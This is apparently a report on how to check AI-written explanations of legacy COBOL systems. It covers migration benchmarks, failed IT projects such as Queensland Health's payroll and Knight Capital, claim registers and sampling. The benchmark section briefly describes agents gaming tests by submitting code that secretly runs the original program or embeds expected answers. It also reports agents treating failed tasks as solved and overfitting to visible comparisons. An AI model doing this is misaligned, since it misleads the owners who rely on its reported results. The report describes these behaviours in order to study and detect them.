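|---|---|---|
| Old programs | COBOL applications | 10 in COBOL and 30 in modern languages |
| New language | C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust | Java for the COBOL programs; the same five languages for the others |
| What the score measures | Share of migrations that pass every test | Average share of tests passed |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.9% | 65.1% |

The choice of model doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65.1% on the Vals benchmark. The scoring method doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI's is stricter. A migration that passes 99 of 100 tests adds nothing to OpenAI's score but counts as 99% in Vals AI's.

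The modern languages don't explain it either. They make up three quarters of the Vals score, and COBOL makes up the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65.1% overall and averaged 63.5% on the modern languages, so it must have scored about 70% on the COBOL programs (4 × 65.1 − 3 × 63.5). The same calculation gives 68% for GPT-6 Astra.

Vals AI chose COBOL programs that would test file formats, batch jobs, terminal screens and data that persists from one run to the next, all of which are hard to reproduce exactly. The number of tests also matters when a migration has to pass all of them. If a new program had a 99% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass 10 tests 90% of the time, 100 tests 37% of the time, and 400 tests only 2% of the time. Vals AI uses roughly 100 to 400 tests for each program migrated to a modern language. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the tests in 89 of the 120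 migrations to modern languages, but it didn't pass all of them in any. Claude Fable 5 passed all of the tests in six migrations.

More reasoning cut failures from 13.4% to 2.1% in OpenAI's evaluation, so a different reasoning setting could account for some of the gap. Vals AI has replaced this version of its benchmark with one that has revised tests, so some of the original tests may have been faulty. OpenAI was also grading its own models. A bank can't use either number to predict the result on its own system, but it can require a migration to pass every test, as OpenAI did, and use a variety of tests, as Vals AI did.

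Neither score measures how well the models explain programs. A model could match on every test without understanding the original program, by submitting a Java program that secretly runs it. Vals AI therefore uses a separate check that gives zero to any submission that does this or contains the expected answers.

### Errors that an agent can't see

*Legacy-Bench* is a benchmark from Factory, which sells an AI coding agent called Droid. Droid came first, solving 42.5% of the tasks with GPT-5.3 Codex, while OpenAI's own agent solved 39.4% with the same model (Factory, *Legacy Bench*, 2026). The ranking deserves little weight because Factory was evaluating its own product, and the April 2026 scores are out of date.

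Agents benefited from retrying when they could see their errors. Tchourakov and colleagues report that agents did best at fixing bugs in Java 7, where a failing program stops and shows which line caused the problem. They did worst at fixing COBOL, where a faulty program often runs to the end and produces output that looks right. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of 275 instead of 125. This made the totals wrong, but 24 of the 29 hidden tests still passed, and the agent had no sign of the error. In 97% of all failures, the agents treated the task as solved.

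Visible errors may explain only part of the gap between the languages, because models have also seen much more Java than COBOL in training. Still, comparing outputs would reveal the payroll error. An agent that could run the old program on the same employee would see that it returns 125 where the agent's own code returns 275, and could try again. The owner should show the agent only some of these comparisons, because an agent that sees them all may write code that works only for those cases.

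### What a comparison of outputs misses

The 3/n rule also applies to random comparisons, so rare differences may remain even when a thousand accounts match. According to *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, even comprehensive testing by users gives only a limited guarantee that the new system will work as the old one did.

Some code runs too rarely to appear in a comparison. A parallel run from March to June doesn't include the year-end job, however many accounts it covers. The bank can copy its data to a test system, set the date to December 31 and run both versions there. It should do the same for February 29 and any other date that the code mentions. A list of the paragraphs of code that never ran during the parallel run would show where else to look.

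A new system can also produce the right results at the wrong time. If it calculates every fee correctly but finishes at ten in the morning, the branches will open with yesterday's balances. Running jobs in parallel instead of in sequence can cause a subtler problem, because the fee then depends on whether a customer's payment arrives before or after the fee job reads the account. A test with a small file on a lightly loaded machine is unlikely to reveal either problem.

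Programs also have effects outside the files that testers compare. The old job may print a letter, delete a temporary record, or leave a file that another department's program collects at midnight. Testers find a missing effect only if they know to look for it. Recording the programs' use of external resources helps if the record is complete. Parallel runs don't test these effects well because the bank has to hold back the new system's letters and payments, so nobody learns whether they would have arrived.

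The hardest differences to judge are old faults that somebody depends on. Suppose the bank's accounts department noticed years ago that the old system charges a fee of only 500 on a balance of 100,000, and its staff now add the missing 1,000 by hand. The replacement charges 1,500. A programmer sees the difference in the comparison and marks it as an old bug that the new system fixes. The staff go on adding 1,000, so the customer pays 2,500. Neither program's output shows the manual correction, so the programmer could only have learned of it by asking the accounts department. It would have been safer to reproduce the fee of 500 at first and change it to 1,500 on the day the staff stopped adding the 1,000.

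## What failed migrations show about misunderstood systems

The software works at the bank that overcharges its customers by 1,000, but the bank is wrong about what its own staff do. Real projects usually fail for several reasons at once, and it takes a thorough investigation to separate a false belief about a system from poor testing, an overloaded server or a rushed schedule. Investigators have tried to do this for four well-known failures: a hospital payroll in Queensland, Australia (2010), a software update at the American trading firm Knight Capital (2012), the Canadian government's payroll (2016) and the British bank TSB's move to a new platform (2018). All four happened before language models could explain old code, so the false beliefs came from people. Investigators studied these failures because they were unusually bad, and four cases can't show how common each cause is.

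### Queensland Health's payroll

Queensland Health, which runs the state's public hospitals, paid about 78,000 employees with a system called LATTICE. The supplier stopped supporting it in mid-2008, and the state hired IBM to build an interim replacement. After the replacement went live on March 14, 2010, many employees received the wrong pay or none. Chesterman (2013), in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry*, concluded that the project might be the worst failure of public administration in Australia. He was a retired judge with the power to demand documents, and his account is the most detailed of the four.

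IBM's price for the system rose from A$6.2 million to A$25.7 million, but the estimated bill for running it over eight years was A$1.2 billion. Processing each fortnight's pay took about 1,000 people. In August 2013 it still took more than 800, according to the Queensland Government (2013).

One false belief was about a different system, the payroll that the state had already built for its Department of Housing. IBM proposed to start from it and called it a "well understood and manageable baseline." Housing had no rosters and only a few groups of pay rules, while Queensland Health had 221 such groups. The hospitals were also going to apply those rules with a program called Workbrain, which Housing didn't use. An IBM consultant told the inquiry that a basic code review would have shown serious faults in Housing's payroll, but he didn't know of any such review before IBM agreed to build on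 it.

Chesterman rejected IBM's argument at the inquiry that "payroll is payroll." Although both departments belonged to the same government and would use the same core software, he thought it was obvious without a code review how little they had in common.

The state and IBM also misunderstood each other. IBM intended to build a system that met whatever requirements the state gave it. Some officials assumed that IBM had promised a payroll system that paid people correctly, whether or not anyone had told IBM all the rules. In Australia, a document called an award sets the pay and conditions for a type of job. John Gower of IBM confirmed that the new system would ignore any award rule that Queensland Health hadn't mentioned.

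The two sides in Queensland's payroll project allowed about a month for collecting requirements. The head of technology at another hospital group told the inquiry that he had spent three years on that stage of a successful project. Queensland's list of requirements was in effect an explanation of the payroll that left a lot out. The two sides later changed the contract about 220 times, often because they had "missed" a requirement.

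### Tests that went beyond the list

IBM kept a table that linked each requirement to its tests, much as extraction tools link each business rule to COBOL code. The state refused to accept the table as complete, and the table caused many arguments.

The state told Brett Cowan, who managed the last round of acceptance tests for an outside firm, to ignore the table. With help from payroll experts, he ran realistic cases and checked whether each employee would get the right pay. Over four rounds, testers recorded 2,422 defects. IBM's test manager said that about 24% of the serious ones were duplicates, false alarms or impossible to reproduce, which still leaves many serious defects.

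Chesterman concluded that Cowan would have missed very many defects that affected pay if he had tested only the requirements in IBM's original table. The table had the same gaps as the system because IBM had built both from what the state had told it. Tests built only from an AI explanation would likewise miss whatever the explanation left out.

### Known defects and the fear of a collapse

By the time the payroll went live, failure to act on known defects and warnings was a bigger problem than ignorance. The project's own rules required IBM to fix every serious defect before the system could leave testing. Managers reclassified some defects as less serious, and later replaced the rule with one that required only a plan for dealing with serious defects. In January 2010 Cowan warned that his tests had covered only 60% of the situations the payroll would have to handle, and that the rest probably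 contained more defects. Earlier, in late 2008, a processing run that was supposed to take six hours had taken more than ten, and the state let the project continue.

Managers went ahead largely because they believed LATTICE could collapse at any moment and leave everybody unpaid. But a team of government engineers had kept it running for 20 months without the supplier. Chesterman didn't dismiss the risk, but he criticized officials for not weighing it calmly against the known defects, and for not looking harder at upgrading LATTICE or arranging more support.

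Even with a perfect explanation of LATTICE's pay rules, they couldn't have known how long the system would keep running. That depended on aging components, engineers who hadn't built it, and how many changes the next pay agreements would require.

Some faults after the launch had nothing to do with the old system. When payroll staff created two files in the same second, the new system gave both the same identifier and processed only one. Workbrain froze or locked people out, perhaps because too many in one area were using it at once. Queensland Health had also moved payroll work from individual hospitals to central hubs, where staff no longer knew each employee's usual arrangements. IBM blamed the wrong pay on problems outside the software. Chesterman accepted that these problems had contributed but found that the software was also at fault.

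### What did LATTICE do when there was no roster?

Three years after the launch, people who had worked on the payroll still disagreed about how LATTICE had handled employees with no roster. Janette Jones, the director of payroll, said it had assigned them a default roster, so they at least received their basic pay. She said the new system came with a new rule, "no roster, no pay," and that this was why many staff went unpaid.

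Brendan Pollock, an analyst on the Workbrain team, said the rule already existed under LATTICE. The new system could fall back on regular rosters or contracted hours for most employees. Casual staff had neither, so they went unpaid under both systems if nobody entered their claim forms. Chesterman accepted this account and called the rule a distraction.

Both accounts are plausible, and both came from people who would be expected to know. A tester with access to LATTICE could have settled the matter by leaving out one permanent employee's roster and one casual employee's claim, then checking what each was paid.

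### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital wasn't replacing an old system. It was adding a feature to a program that sent share orders to stock exchanges, and it accidentally started some old code. In the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), US market regulators describe what happened:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which filled a customer's order by sending out smaller ones. The code stayed on its servers.
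2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's *flag*, a yes-or-no setting that had once started it. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician didn't copy the new code to one of the eight servers.
4. On August 1, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. It kept sending out more orders because it no longer had a working counter to stop it.

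Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 45 minutes. The company lost more than $460 million. It also agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges (SEC, 2013).

Knight's staff believed that the flag started the new feature, which was true in the new source code and on seven of the eight servers. An AI model that correctly explained the new code would still have been wrong about the eighth server, which wasn't running it. An explanation of Power Peg as it stood after 2005 could have revealed that it would never stop. But Knight already planned to delete Power Peg, and another reason to delete it wouldn't have made the technician copy the new code to the eighth server.

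The main failures were in deployment and monitoring. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled," and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. These emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived.

The program also did not check that Knight traded no more shares for an order than the customer had asked for. The regulators criticized the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped the trading even if everyone at Knight had forgotten that Power Peg existed.

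### Phoenix and TSB were not ready

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) covers the replacement of a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies about $22 billion a year. When the new system, Phoenix, went live in 2016, it couldn't process requests for retroactive pay.

*An ‘incomprehensible failure’*, in Canadian HR Reporter, quotes the auditors' finding that the department had known about many of the critical weaknesses before the launch. A better explanation of the old payroll system wouldn't have helped managers who already knew that the new one lacked a basic function.

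Money and reporting lines explain more of Phoenix's failure. The government approved $155 million for the system in 2009, but IBM told it in 2012 that Phoenix would cost $274 million, according to IT Business' *Auditor general calls Phoenix pay system rollout an ‘incomprehensible failure’*. The department's deputy minister never received independent information showing that Phoenix wasn't ready. Federal Retirees' *Auditor General Report on Phoenix Pay System an “incomprehensible failure”* (2018) describes how executives put the schedule and budget ahead of what the system could do, and how warnings from the pay center and departments were ignored or not well understood. Any misunderstanding among managers was probably about these warnings rather than the old code.

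TSB's failure had even less to do with old code. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to Proteo4UK, a British version of its Spanish owner's banking platform. Up to 1.9 million customers couldn't bank online, some for several weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. Tech Monitor puts the cost to the bank at £366 million.

The law firm Slaughter and May reviewed the failure and concluded that the new platform hadn't been ready. Computer Weekly reports that the tests were too small to show what would happen when all of TSB's customers were using the platform. FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review* reports that Sabis, a sister company that supplied the platform, had recommended testing only one of the data centers to avoid interrupting cash machines. TSB accepted that tests "across both systems," apparently the two data centers,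 might have revealed the problems in time.

Slaughter and May also found a failure of management. Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider* explains that TSB didn't assess Sabis as it would have assessed an outside supplier, because both belonged to the same group. TSB's chairman objected that the review didn't give the full picture. Nothing in the lawyers' reported findings suggests that anyone had misread the old platform, and knowing exactly how it calculated interest would not have shown how many customers the new one could serve.

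### Which check would have caught each mistake?

The checks described so far would have exposed some of these false beliefs but not others. Phoenix is not in this table because its managers already knew about many of the weaknesses.

| False belief | Running the program | Comparing outputs | Asking people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing's payroll is a good basis for the hospitals' | Yes, with a hospital roster | Yes | Yes, and this is the quickest |
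| IBM's list contains every important pay rule | Only with cases from outside the list | Yes, for rules that apply during the comparison | Partly, because people forget exceptions |
| "No roster, no pay" is a new rule | Yes | Yes, if a roster is missing | No, because insiders disagreed |
| LATTICE is about to collapse | No | No | Partly, by asking its engineers and supplier |
| Knight's flag starts the new code on every server | Yes, on all eight | Yes, by comparing servers | No, because staff knew only what they had intended |
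| TSB's new platform can serve every customer | Only at full scale | No | Partly, by asking independent experts |

Comparing the new payroll's outputs with LATTICE's would probably have helped Queensland most. The project decided early not to test the new system in full against LATTICE, and it didn't reconsider when the defects mounted. A comparison could have exposed a missing award rule as soon as somebody worked a shift it applied to, even if everyone had forgotten to mention the rule.

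A parallel run of one fortnight wouldn't have been long enough, though. Jane Stewart, a senior official at the government's technology agency, considered the first real pay run a success. The second, which was the first to include corrections to earlier pay, went worse. Phoenix had similar trouble with retroactive pay. A parallel payroll run should therefore continue until it has processed plenty of late changes.

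LATTICE would also have been an incomplete oracle, because some awards were too complicated for it and staff applied them by hand. If the new system had omitted the same awards, its output could have matched LATTICE's and still been wrong. The new payroll needed to match what employees received after this manual work.

Knight's testers would have had to try every server to be sure of reaching the faulty one. A test order sent to one server at random had a one in eight chance of reaching it, and orders sent to four different servers had a one in two chance. Comparing the files on all eight servers would have been easier, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the code.

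### Failure rates depend on what counts as a failure

People who sell or oppose modernization projects often quote a failure rate. Before relying on one, an owner should find out who counted the projects, how they chose them, and what they meant by failure. Queensland's payroll shows how much the definition of failure matters.

| Test of success | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the system go live? | Yes |
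| Did IBM deliver it for the original price? | No, it cost more than four times as much |
| Did IBM deliver it on time? | No, it took three times as long |
| Did the first pay run succeed? | Yes, according to Stewart |
| Was the system stable a year later? | No, not until about November 2011 |

Some witnesses involved in the project told the inquiry that it had been a success, so a survey that relied on their answers would have counted it as one.

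Chesterman quotes a Western Australian regulator, which reported in 2011 that no Australian government had achieved a "fully successful" version of shared corporate services, the kind of centralization that Queensland was attempting. "Fully" makes this a strict test, so the finding doesn't mean that every attempt failed completely. Queensland's wider program doesn't count as a full success, but it had put new finance systems into about 12 agencies before the state abandoned it.

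A failure rate also doesn't show why the projects failed. If half of all migrations failed, and most of those failed for the same reasons as TSB's, better explanations of old code would prevent very few of the failures.

### Tracing a failure to an AI explanation

Establishing that a migration failed because an AI model explained the old system wrongly would be harder still. An investigator would need to have the explanation, show that programmers relied on it, and trace a wrong result to it. In Queensland, people recorded that they had missed requirements, but Chesterman found no sign of an adequate inquiry into how they missed them. If a model had written the list of requirements, an investigator could not tell from the same records whether the model left out a rule or a person deleted it.

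Most organizations also have little reason to publish such evidence. These four failures became public because employees went unpaid, customers lost access to their accounts or the stock market was disrupted. If testers catch a false claim before the launch, they will probably log it as an ordinary defect. If they miss one that causes a one-cent error on each account, perhaps nobody will notice.

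Even a formal investigation may not establish why a migration failed. Chesterman complained that many witnesses had forgotten important events and that some of their answers were dishonest. Tech Monitor reports that Slaughter and May met "obstacles" when they tried to analyze the defects in TSB's platform. A shortage of failures confirmed to come from wrong AI explanations would therefore be weak evidence that such explanations are safe to rely on. To trace a failure, an owner has to keep every version of the explanation and a record of which new code came from which claim.

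## Deciding how far to rely on an explanation

Keeping such records and testing claims both take work. Proving every statement in a long explanation would take an owner too much work, and few uses of the explanation require it. It makes more sense to match the evidence to the harm a false claim could do.

| Use of the explanation | Likely harm from a false claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
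| Orienting a new developer | Some wasted hours | Links to the code, and an error rate from a random sample |
| Planning a change | A wrong estimate, or damage to another job | A test of each claim the plan depends on, and a search for other code that uses the same fields |
| Rebuilding the program from the explanation | Wrong fees for many customers | A test or proof of every critical claim, a sample of the rest, a search for omissions, and a comparison of the old and new outputs |
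| Answering a regulator | A false official statement | A test or proof of every claim in the answer, on the version of the program in question, and documents for any statement about intent |

An explanation needs the most checking when a bank uses it to answer a regulator, even if the answer contains only three claims. A bank that rebuilds a program can still catch a false claim when it compares the old and new outputs, but there is no similar test for a letter once the bank has sent it. The regulator may also ask about the past. To explain the fees it charged in 2023, the bank has to run the version of the program it used then, built with the same copybooks and compiler settings.

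Explanations also get reused. A bank might order one to help new staff learn a system and, two years later, give it to the team rebuilding that system. The team can't tell from a general label such as "reviewed" which claims it can rely on, so the bank should record its evidence for each claim separately.

### A register of claims

A claim register is a list with one entry for each claim. Here are four entries for the late-fee job:

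| Claim | What it rests on | Evidence | Reviewer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 01 accounts more than 30 days late pay 1.5%, cut off to the cent, on balances up to 66,666.66 | SET-LATE-FEE, the copybook, IBM's compiler | Solver proof; runs at 30 and 31 days and at the balance limit | J. Park | Verified |
| A type 01 account 45 days late with a balance of 100,000.00 pays 500.00 | SET-LATE-FEE, the copybook, IBM's compiler | One run | J. Park | Verified |
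| The job skips any account whose record it can't read | READ-ACCOUNT | None yet | None | Unverified |
| Type 07 was once a product with a standing charge | Nothing in the code | No ticket, contract or witness found | M. Osei | Unverifiable |

"Verified" means little unless the evidence is shown beside it. The proof covers every balance up to the limit, while the single run covers one account, which is enough only because the claim is about one account. The reviewer's job is to confirm that the test or proof means the same as the English sentence, and that it would have failed if the sentence were false.

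A claim is unverified if nobody has checked it yet, and unverifiable if no run of the program could settle it and nobody has found a document or witness that could. Most unverifiable claims are about intent. Staff may be tempted to call a claim unverifiable when it is only hard to test, so the register should require a reason for the label. If a claim fails its test, the owner corrects it and keeps the old wording in the history, in case somebody has already built something based on it.

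Much of this can be automated. Extraction tools such as Kalohia's already link each rule to its code, which fills in most of the second column. People still have to supply or approve the evidence.

### When a claim expires

A verified claim may no longer hold after someone edits the files it depends on. To detect edits, software can calculate a *hash* for each file, a short code that changes if the file does. When a hash changes, the software marks every claim that depends on that file as unverified and reruns the claim's tests. The claim is verified again if they all pass, but a person has to review it if any fail.

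Suppose the bank widens LATE-FEE from three whole digits to five. That edit changes the copybook but not the text of SET-LATE-FEE. The claim about balances up to 66,666.66 is still true and its tests pass, but the claim that a balance of 100,000.00 leads to a fee of 500.00 is now false, because the program charges 1,500.00. A register that linked claims only to paragraphs would still list both as verified.

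New code is harder to handle. If a programmer adds a paragraph that waives small fees, no existing claim will list that paragraph as a dependency. The register therefore needs to list the fields each claim is about, so that claims about late fees expire when any new code writes to LATE-FEE.

Some changes don't alter any files. Another department may start sending a new type of account, or the data may change while its description stays the same, as happened with Social Security's death records. It is wise to rerun all the tests once a year and after any compiler upgrade. This takes little work for claims with automatic tests and a lot for claims that somebody approved by reading, which is another reason to prefer tests.

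### How many claims to check

Suppose an explanation of the bank's overnight jobs contains 2,000 claims. Staff check 300 chosen at random and find none wrong. By the 3/n rule, the bank can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% (3/300) of the claims are false, which still allows for about 20 false claims.

The exact limit is slightly lower because the 300 are a large part of the list. If D claims are false, the probability that the sample misses all of them is about

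(1 − 300/2,000)ᴰ = 0.85ᴰ.

The chance that the check would miss every false claim is 5.4% if there are 18 and 4.6% if there are 19, so the bank can rule out 19 at the 95% level but not 18. All 18 would be among the 1,700 claims that nobody checked.

The sample gives a good estimate of the overall error rate, but it will probably miss any particular claim. If exactly one claim is false and somebody's pension depends on it, the sample has only a 15% chance of including it. So the bank should first pick out the critical claims, such as those that involve large sums, legal duties or effects that are hard to reverse, and check every one. If there are 40, a random sample of 300 would include only about six of them. Checking all 40 and then sampling 300 of the other 1,960 takes 340 checks.

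The 1% limit depends on finding no errors. If one of the 300 is wrong, the limit rises to about 31 false claims in 2,000, and if three are wrong, it rises to about 51. Those errors may also have a common cause, such as a copybook that the model misread, so the staff should check every other claim based on the same file.

The limit also depends on how well the checkers spot false claims. If they accept half of the false claims they see, a clean sample of 300 counts as only 150, and the limit doubles to about 40. That rate is plausible, since one group of students in the study by Staats and colleagues did worse. The staff should therefore test the sampled claims by running the program wherever they can. Confidence scores like those of Colombo and colleagues can help decide which claims to read first, but they shouldn't replace the random sample.

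To look for omissions, the bank has to sample the code instead. Staff pick branches at random, decide whether each one matters, and look for it in the explanation.

### Practice at BNP Paribas and Anthropic

The French bank BNP Paribas has used language models on a large scale to document its COBOL code. Latreche, Marsot and colleagues (2026) described the bank's documentation pipeline in *LLM-Assisted Retro-Documentation for Legacy COBOL Applications in Banking*, presented in April at ICSE, a software engineering conference. The pipeline runs on computers cut off from outside networks. Experts validate the steps that prepare the code, and the models then write technical and business documentation. Language models and human reviewers assess the documentation for fidelity, readability and relevance to the business.

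A single model produced the most factually accurate documents, while several models working together better captured what the code meant to the business. Latreche and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and abstraction. The result would make sense if business meaning depends partly on intent, which a model has to infer. A bank could use both kinds of document, as long as it marks the business interpretations as unverified until someone finds support for them. Models and people reading the code can also make the same mistakes, so a bank that copies this design should also test critical claims by running the original program.

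For migrations, Anthropic advises developers to start by building a "judge", which is a set of tests, not an AI model, that can run on both the old code and the new. The developers confirm that the original code passes, then break the code on purpose and confirm that it fails. Anthropic sells the coding agent involved, but its advice is less self-serving than most because it makes the agent's mistakes easier to find.

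Owners can apply the same check to the tests in a claim register. Suppose the test for "accounts more than 30 days late pay a fee" uses an account 60 days late. If somebody changes the 30 to 45 in a copy of the program, the test will still pass, so it is poor evidence that the threshold is 30 days. A test using an account 31 days late would correctly fail.

Even thorough checks miss faults. In one of Anthropic's examples, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, used AI agents to move it to another programming language in less than two weeks. The new version had about a million lines and passed all of Bun's existing tests before the developers adopted it, but nineteen faults that weren't in the old version turned up afterward. Bun's creator knew the original code well, an advantage the owner of a legacy system may not have. In another project, a developer compared the old and new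 programs in seven realistic scenarios until they matched. Claude then wrote its own tests, ran them for four nights, and found small problems that the scenarios had missed.

Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes the same problem in a live system. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week, but Anthropic couldn't trust it without a way to compare it with the old code. Customers of such a system often rely on quirks that no test covers, so Anthropic checked the new system against the existing one.

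Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* recommends defining a project's "target, certificate, and promotion policy." For an explanation, the equivalents would be its intended use, the evidence needed for that use, and who may approve it. An owner should write these down early because standards tend to slip near a deadline, as they did in Queensland's payroll project.

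### What US bank regulators ask for

The main US guidance on model risk covers neither the late-fee job nor the AI that explains it. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and concerns models in the banking sense, such as methods for estimating how many borrowers will default. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic, rule-based processes, and the late-fee job is both. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the guidance's statement that generative AI is "not within the scope of this guidance."

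That doesn't exempt banks from managing the risk. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says generative AI remains subject to the risk management and governance that regulators expect of banks in general. The regulators also plan to request information about how banks use it.

In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners. It lists 16 areas, including testing, human oversight, and documentation and auditability (OCC, 2026). It calls all kinds of AI "Super Intelligence", after an executive order in October. Newsroom America reports that the framework is a resource for examiners, not a new set of expectations for banks.

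The framework's central principle is that controls should depend on the possible consequences of a failure, not on how sophisticated the AI is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. An AI tool that writes documentation is a drafting aid when new developers use the documentation to get oriented. But if the bank rebuilds its late-fee job from that documentation, a mistake can affect every customer's account. A bank that follows this principle would classify the tool by how people use its output, and reclassify it when that use changes.

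The OCC discloses that AI helped prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. That may be enough for a policy document, but a bank that had to justify its late fees to an examiner would be in a stronger position with a register of who checked each claim and how.

### What checking costs

The most detailed figures on time saved come from Kalohia's test, where his system cut the hours of analysis by about 70%. The hours for manual work look more like an estimate than a measurement. For three of the four kinds of code, they imply a speed of exactly 312.5 lines an hour, or 2,500 lines in an eight-hour day, and people are unlikely to analyze different kinds of code at the same speed. The accuracy of the 70% figure therefore depends on the accuracy of that assumed speed.

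If the figures are right, the company could spend over an hour testing each rule before it lost all the time the system saved. The system saved 7,566 hours. If the company's programs average as many rules as those in the experts' sample, they have about 5,500 rules in total, so the saving is about 80 minutes per rule. The time available per rule is probably longer, because the experts made sure to include highly complex programs, which probably raised the sample's average. It isn't clear how much of the analysts' review the published hours already include.

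Checking a sample takes much less time than checking every claim. If each check takes half an hour, the 340 checks in the bank's plan take 170 hours, and checking all 2,000 claims takes 1,000 hours. The first few checks will take longer because somebody has to set up a copy of the live system to run them on.

The price of the AI alone can understate what a project costs. Anthropic puts the model usage for Bun at about $165,000 and compares this with $3 million to $4 million for a four-year project by hand. The lower figure leaves out the developers' time, and the same guide advises them to spend most of their hours writing and testing the rules that the agents follow. BCG's *Six Myths CIOs Must Avoid in AI-Based IT Modernization* (2026) promises productivity gains of more than 40% "when managed properly." BCG advises companies on such projects, and its claim is hard to disprove because any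 project that gains less can be called badly managed. MITRE, which isn't selling a tool, concluded in 2025 that models were promising for this work but still required human intervention and oversight. An owner should budget for that human work as well.

### Does anybody still understand the system?

A bank could verify all 2,000 claims and still have nobody on its staff who understands the late-fee job. Pacheco (2026) argues in *Comprehension Trap* that many teams are heading toward this situation. AI has made it easy to produce text about old systems, but people read and understand it no faster than before. He describes someone who asks an AI agent what a batch job does, skims the start of a 4,000-word answer and shares the summary. Three weeks later the job fails because of a condition described in the answer's eleventh paragraph.

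Pacheco argues that a developer who spends two painful weeks tracing an old program learns to predict what it will do in a new situation, while one who gets an answer from an AI in eight seconds has to ask again when the program does something else. Conversations with the AI are also private, so eight colleagues can end up with eight different accounts of the system and never find out. He calls the result *comprehension debt*, the gap between what a team's code contains and what the team can explain. On this view, verifying documents doesn't make an organization less dependent if nobody has absorbed them.

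The reply is that owners of legacy systems have little to rely on now, so a tested, searchable account is clearly better than none. Anthropic describes COBOL systems whose institutional knowledge survives only in the code, a loss that AI didn't cause. With the register, a developer can look up type 07, find the run that shows the charge of 25, and repeat it. The register also remains useful if the bank stops using the model that wrote the claims, because the tests run without the model.

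*Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) takes a position between the two. Pacheco credits Osmani with writing about comprehension debt, and Osmani agrees that the code of an old system no longer fully describes how it behaves. He proposes making the hidden constraints visible and proving that each change respects them, which is close to what a claim register does.

A register resolves part of Pacheco's complaint, because the condition in the eleventh paragraph would have its own entry and test, and a developer who searched for it would find it. It doesn't address his point about prediction. When a job fails at night for a reason that no claim covers, the staff need to know how the parts fit together, and looking up entries is a slow way to find out.

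Neither Pacheco nor Anthropic reports measurements of how much this matters. A bank could test this by putting a fault in a copy of the late-fee job and timing how long two groups of developers take to find it. One group would have the register, and the other would have traced the code by hand. The bank could also ask both groups to predict the fees on ten unusual accounts.

The bank can have the developers who will maintain the system do the 340 checks themselves. They would write down what they expect the program to do, run it, and work out why whenever they were wrong. Pacheco thinks this is much of what people lose when they only ask for answers. It is slower than hiring a contractor, but the bank has to pay somebody to do the checks anyway.

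## What this shows about AI accounts of other opaque systems

A developer who traces the late-fee job by hand reaches an IF statement that somebody wrote. A neural network, the kind of program behind language models, has no equivalent statement to find, because training produces its behavior by adjusting millions or billions of numbers. Researchers now have AI models explain parts of these networks in English, and users ask models to explain their own answers. Many of the checks that work on explanations of COBOL also work on these explanations, but they can confirm or refute fewer claims.

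### Hidden functions with known definitions

An explanation of a network is hard to grade when nobody knows the right answer. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) got around this in *FIND* by building over 2,000 small functions that resembled parts of networks. Some did arithmetic, some edited text, and some responded to words on a topic such as road transport. Some also had exceptions. One returned a country's capital unless the country was in South America. A model could run each function on any inputs it chose but couldn't see the code. It then had to describe the function, and sometimes also write code that did the same thing.

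The best model, GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. On the text functions, its success rate was 23% when the researchers ran its code and compared the results with the real function's, but 82% when they graded its English descriptions. To grade a description, another model read it and picked the matching example from three, two of which came from other functions. A vague description can pass this test. If a function reverses a word and changes one letter, "reverses the word" is probably enough to pick the right example.

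GPT-4 could also collect the right data and describe it wrongly. One function's output fell from 9.7 to 0.7, mostly as the input rose from 4 to 8. GPT-4 tried every whole number in that range and got 8.05 for an input of 5, but wrote that the function returns 0.7 for every input above 0. Checking the description against these results would have exposed the error.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so these rates are out of date. The design is still useful because it measures how accurately a model explains systems that somebody understands. Schwettmann and colleagues also found that models missed small exceptions, a familiar problem in explanations of COBOL code.

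### Scoring the description of a neuron

A *neuron* in a network is a unit that produces a number, called its activation, for each token of text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out their method, which has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts in which the neuron was especially active, with each activation converted to a whole number from 0 to 10. It writes a short description, such as "days of the week."
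2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some other excerpts, and predicts the activation for each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* tests descriptions of neurons in the same way that somebody could test an explanation of a billing program, by working out a customer's fee from the explanation and comparing it with the fee the program charges. OpenAI's summary reports that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

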